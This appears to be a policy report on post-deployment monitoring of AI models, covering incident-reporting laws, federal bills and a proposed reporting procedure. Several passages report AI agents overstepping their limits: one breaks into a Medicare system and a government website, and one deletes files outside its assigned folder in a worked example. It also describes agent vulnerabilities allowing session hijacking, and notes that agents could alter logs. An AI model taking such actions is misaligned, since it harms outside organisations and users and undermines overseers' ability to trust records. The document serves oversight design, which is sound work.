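A first report is usually incomplete, so the authority needs the power to request the logs, test results and model versions behind it. The EU's AI Office has this power over developers of general-purpose models. New York's new office may write rules requiring more information after an incident. SB 53 gives Cal OES no specific power to demand a follow-up, and CAISI gets what developers agree to share.

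Developers also need one place to send a report. From January 2027, they will have to send reports to four offices about any event that qualifies under all three state laws. Each office will then hold details an attacker would want, such as how a model got into a server that its owner hasn't repaired yet.

A common form lets officials compare reports and recognise when two reports describe the same event. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, such as the harm, the economic sector and the model's task. Only seven are mandatory. The framework could let a French hospital regulator and a Japanese consumer agency describe an event in the same terms, but no country has to use it, and the EU and California have their own forms. Tanjaya and Pratt list the lack of standards and established norms among the main obstacles to sharing information on a model's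 effects. A useful first step would be to require the exact model version on every form. California's law doesn't currently require it.

### Judging a report and acting on it

In the US, reports go to state disaster agencies and a financial regulator, while the experts who can test a model work at CAISI. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass reports to the federal government, so CAISI could examine the technical ones under a standing arrangement without a new law. The EU's AI Office both receives reports and tests models, which is a better design if it can hire enough engineers.

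Confidentiality is the requirement that governments have met most fully. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the EU keeps its reports confidential too. But there is no rule on when secrecy ends. Stein and colleagues warn that in other industries where governments have promised full confidentiality for monitoring data, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. An authority could publish the date and the kind of harm immediately, and keep the method of an attack secret until developers have fixed the flaw.

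The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, but SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES order anyone to correct the fault. An official whose only option is to shut down a model used by millions will probably wait too long, so authorities also need milder powers, such as ordering a developer to disable one tool or tell its deployers which version is faulty.

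The biggest gap is that neither Article 55 nor any of the three state laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn other developers or the organisation that a model attacked. A good warning would include a test that lets competitors find out within hours whether their own models have the flaw. *Trust but Verify* predicts that many governments will want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. A shared list of emergency contacts in each country would be an easy first step. With such a list, OpenAI would not have had to send news of the Medicare break-in to an inbox for public tips.

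### What CAISI and the UK institute exchange with developers

CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In return, it planned to suggest safety improvements. The agreements allow for testing released models, but they were not set up to supply the government with usage figures or a developer's own incident records.

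Developers can use the findings they get back to fix security flaws. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, after its release and found two new vulnerabilities. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them. But an agreement between one developer and one institute doesn't by itself get the warning to a competitor whose agent has the same weakness.

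The UK institute's arrangements are similar. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI includes a promise to share more technical information but isn't legally binding. The institute's quick warnings after the Mythos 5 test went further than the agreements are known to require.

More recent US arrangements also focus on new models. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of these models. Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments extend their testing agreements to cover post-release data. This is still a good idea because the contacts and secure channels already exist. Governments could add a clause requesting a monthly count of incidents and the number of conversations with each model version.

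### What developers tell each other

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Engineers at one company can understand another's warning without much explanation, so this channel could be faster than any government's.

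Outsiders can't see how well the forum's agreement works, because they don't know how many warnings the companies exchange or whether anybody acts on them. Developers outside the forum may hear nothing, and the agreement concerns security and dangerous capabilities more than everyday harms like bad medical advice. It also doesn't replace a report to government, since six competitors may share an interest in keeping a fault quiet.

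Antitrust law is another difficulty, because rival companies that discuss a dangerous feature and all delay it may be preventing an accident or agreeing not to compete. A 2015 law protects companies that share information on cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. In July 2026, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to let developers share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. One of its main targets is distillation attacks, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. According to the Congressional Record, Schiff and a Republican co-sponsor also submitted the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

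### Routine data and incident reports

An incident report describes one event in detail. Routine data covers all or a large part of a model's use and arrives on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A government needs both kinds of information to find out whether a harm is common.

Suppose an authority gets five reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine. The reports alone don't show whether these were isolated errors or a small part of a large problem. The developer's usage figures show that people ask this version 2 million questions a month about doses. Engineers rerun typical questions and get a dangerous answer once in 2,000 attempts, which implies about 1,000 dangerous answers a month. If one user in 20 follows such advice, about 50 people a month take a dangerous dose.

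If people asked only 20,000 questions a month, the same fault would produce about ten dangerous answers, and perhaps one person every two months would follow one. The five reports look the same in both cases. The estimate can also be made even if very few victims report what happened, as the evidence from medicine suggests. It relies on a guess that one in 20 people follow the advice, so the authority would want to check that with a survey or hospital records.

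Officials learned from the reports what to test. Usage figures alone would not have revealed the fault, because they show only that people ask about doses.

Stein and colleagues list nine kinds of information that governments could start requesting:

| Information | What it is good for | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total use | Shows which applications are growing and deserve research | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
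| Use by economic sector | Reveals heavy reliance on AI, or on one supplier, in critical sectors | May show competitors where the market has gaps |
| Use by location | Allows comparison of regional AI use with economic results | Same commercial risk |
| Minutes of downtime a month | Helps limit the damage from outages as people come to rely on AI | Competition already rewards reliable service |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or CV screening | Lets regulators start with the most common uses | May reveal market gaps |
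| How much applications use tools such as a web browser | Indicates how far AI can act by itself | The specific tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Supports research on flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Serious privacy concerns, and people who consent may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measures misuse and how well safeguards work | Rewards companies that detect less, and may help attackers |
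| Incident reports | Help prevent repeated failures and respond to crises | Compliance costs, and disagreement over what counts |

Figures on use by sector and purpose, broken down by model version, should probably come first. They contain no conversations, and they would have helped in the CV case, where investigators needed to know how many recruitment products shared a model. Publishing only broad categories, after a delay of a few months, would deal with most of the commercial risk. Chat logs should come last, since a government that holds people's conversations is a danger in itself.

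Governments have collected similar figures from other industries. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. A government could also exempt small companies from its request, just as the EU applies its toughest rules for online platforms only to those with more than 45 million EU users.

Stein and colleagues recommend that officials request one figure at a time, analyse it, judge whether it was useful and use that judgement to choose the next. This makes sense because a government that doesn't yet know much about AI will ask poor questions at first. Writing those questions into a law that takes years to change would be wasteful.

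A national register of models would give governments a place to record the figures. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring developers to confirm or update each entry twice a year, and requiring companies that use a frontier model to check that it is registered. The second requirement would give developers a commercial reason to register.

Some trends don't involve users. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes a bill that would have CAISI monitor how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. A government could miss this trend even if it received every incident report on time, because a company that hands its research over to AI has no incident to report.

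### Volunteers, legal duties and resident examiners

Voluntary sharing is quick to set up and easy to change, and it suits near misses, which companies would resist having to report by law. But it depends on goodwill, so a government may hear mainly from the companies it is least worried about. A company can also stop sharing when the information becomes embarrassing.

A legal duty to report covers both friendly and unfriendly companies. Its weakness is that the developer decides whether an event meets the definition, as OpenAI did with RubyGems, so the authority may never see the events the developer leaves out.

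Resident examiners work inside the company on behalf of the state and can look at the alerts that staff decided not to report. Like bank supervisors, they don't need the company's permission, whereas the assessors now at Anthropic and OpenAI do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House wants frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Unlike resident examiners, these auditors would be hired by the companies they audit.

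Examiners can become too friendly with the people they sit beside, which is why bank regulators rotate them. A few examiners would also have access to a great many secrets, and a government could misuse that access to spy on users or pressure a company it dislikes. Examiners in a developer's office also won't learn what happened to a patient at home.

The three methods work best together. The law would require reports of serious events, examiners would check a sample of what companies left out, and reports of near misses would stay voluntary until officials know which ones are worth requiring.

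### What the federal proposals would add after release

Congress is considering three main proposals. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a fourth approach in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Proposal | How the government would learn of problems | What it could do about them |
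|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports within 72 hours, and licensed private assessors at the largest developers | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval for a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block a release, order an emergency halt and limit how fast capabilities grow |
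| Amodei's proposals | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Block risky training |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would do the most for incident reporting. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to House committees on 23 July. Its main Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, issued a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The reporting details below come from the July text.

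The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists nearly the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, but it doesn't require injury for two of them, which would close the worst gap in the state laws. A developer would have to report stolen model weights or any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but an agent that breaks into a government website during training would arguably qualify.

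Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report from a developer and share it only with staff who need the information. The Under Secretary could add questions to the form by regulation. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, which would help enforcement but add up to 50 places where the reports could leak.

A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day a report is late. Unlike California's penalty, this one would also apply to smaller frontier developers.

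The power to act on a report is much narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, describes the bill as being about visibility with "a big stick attached". The Secretary could not use this power against a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses, because each death would be a separate incident. The incident provisions also do not require anyone to warn other developers or the victim of an attack.

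Another flaw in the bill is that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power than that, the reporting duty would not cover those models, and only Congress could extend it to them.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft by the same sponsors. The July bill narrowed its override of state laws to a few subjects, including incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, so companies might have to file a federal report as well as the state ones.

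#### MONITOR, SAFE AI and Amodei's plan

The MONITOR Act is a licensing scheme, and its strongest control comes before release. Its usefulness after release would depend on whether regulators can reconsider an approval when reports of harm arrive. If they can't, the licence would give them little leverage over faults that only appear in use.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act draft the strongest of the three. Its government evaluators could catch problems that a company would prefer not to report. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could matter more than any reporting deadline, because an organisation attacked by an agent could sue the developer, which would give the developer a financial reason to supervise its agents. The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became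 law, although the Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If it became law in January 2027, most measures would begin in July 2028.

Amodei's plan mostly concerns training and internal use. It includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That would be long enough for officials to receive an incident report due within 72 hours or 15 days and ask questions about it. His proposal for evaluators inside companies could also support monitoring after release, if the law let them examine user reports and alerts as well as new models.

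### Capture, leaks, cost and unread reports

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Supporters of tougher regulation have made a similar accusation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers in October as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in September to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards.

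Regulatory capture is a serious objection to licences, which can keep new competitors out. It is a weaker objection to incident reporting, because most of the work falls on the companies with the most users. The main risk with reporting is a definition of an incident that lets companies leave out embarrassing events. Private assessors could also be captured. The FRONTIER Act would require them to be independent of the AI industry and have Congress's auditors report on their independence every year.

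**Leaks** are a risk because records of unfixed flaws are worth stealing. The authority can reduce this risk by collecting less. Officials need to know on the first day that a method defeats a safeguard, but they can examine the exact prompt on the developer's machines. The developer can also keep its saved logs and send officials only a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the files. If anyone alters the logs later, the code will no longer match. The fingerprint won't reveal changes that an agent made before the developer took it.

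**The cost to small firms** should be low if the law is drafted sensibly. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican sponsors, spares smaller innovators needless paperwork by tying duties to large investments in AI. The bill's audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Any developer above the computing threshold would have to report incidents, but writing a report costs almost nothing compared with training a model at that scale.

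A more realistic danger is that nobody reads the reports. Suppose an office gets 2,000 reports a month from the public and spends 15 minutes on each. That takes 500 hours, or between three and four full-time staff. If 50 of the reports need two days of technical work each, that takes another five people. Fewer than ten people could therefore keep up, which supports Stanford HAI's view that a reporting system doesn't need a huge new agency. But the five technical staff would have to be skilled enough to work at the companies they are examining, and a government salary may not attract them.

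### A procedure that could work

The procedure below combines the best parts of existing laws and proposals. It would apply to a death or serious injury, stolen model weights, a break-in at an outside organisation, a near miss that could easily have led to one of these, or lesser harm that affects many people. Companies would report everything else in a quarterly summary.

| Stage | What the developer sends | Who acts, and how | What outsiders could see |
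|---|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | What happened, the model version, who may be affected, whether the danger continues and a fingerprint of the saved logs | The developer warns the victims. A duty officer at the authority checks that it has, and alerts other developers and governments at risk | An event number, and the dates of discovery, report and warning |
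| Within two weeks | How often the fault appears, how many people were exposed, what the developer has corrected and how it tested the correction | The authority's engineers rerun the test, send it to other developers and order a further correction if needed | Whether the engineers confirmed the correction, and when |
| Within 60 days of the correction, and at most six months after the first report | The cause, how long the fault went unnoticed, what happened to the victims and what will prevent a repeat | The authority closes the case or demands more work | A summary without names or methods of attack |

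Suppose an update on 1 March makes a coding agent delete files outside the folder it was told to use. Staff have good reason to believe this by noon on 4 March, so the first report is due by noon on 5 March. The developer withdraws the update that morning.

By 18 March, tests show that the fault deleted files in one of every 20,000 sessions. Usage records show 6 million sessions with the faulty version, so about 300 users probably lost files, though only 40 have complained. The authority tells the developer to search its records for the other 260 and help them recover what they can. The final report is due on 4 May, 60 days after the correction.

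The last column of the table is a public register, which outsiders can check. A journalist can ask a victim whether the warning arrived on the listed date. Researchers can look for incidents in the news that have no entry. Once publishing a flaw is no longer dangerous, the authority can release the test for it so that anyone can try it on the current model. If an entry has no final report six months after the first one, either the developer or the authority has missed a deadline, and the register should show which.

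A register can't reveal an incident that the developer never reported, so resident examiners would review a random sample of the alerts that its staff had closed without a report. If the developer had wrongly closed 5% of those alerts, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly closed alert. The examiners would publish how many alerts they had read and how many the developer should have reported.
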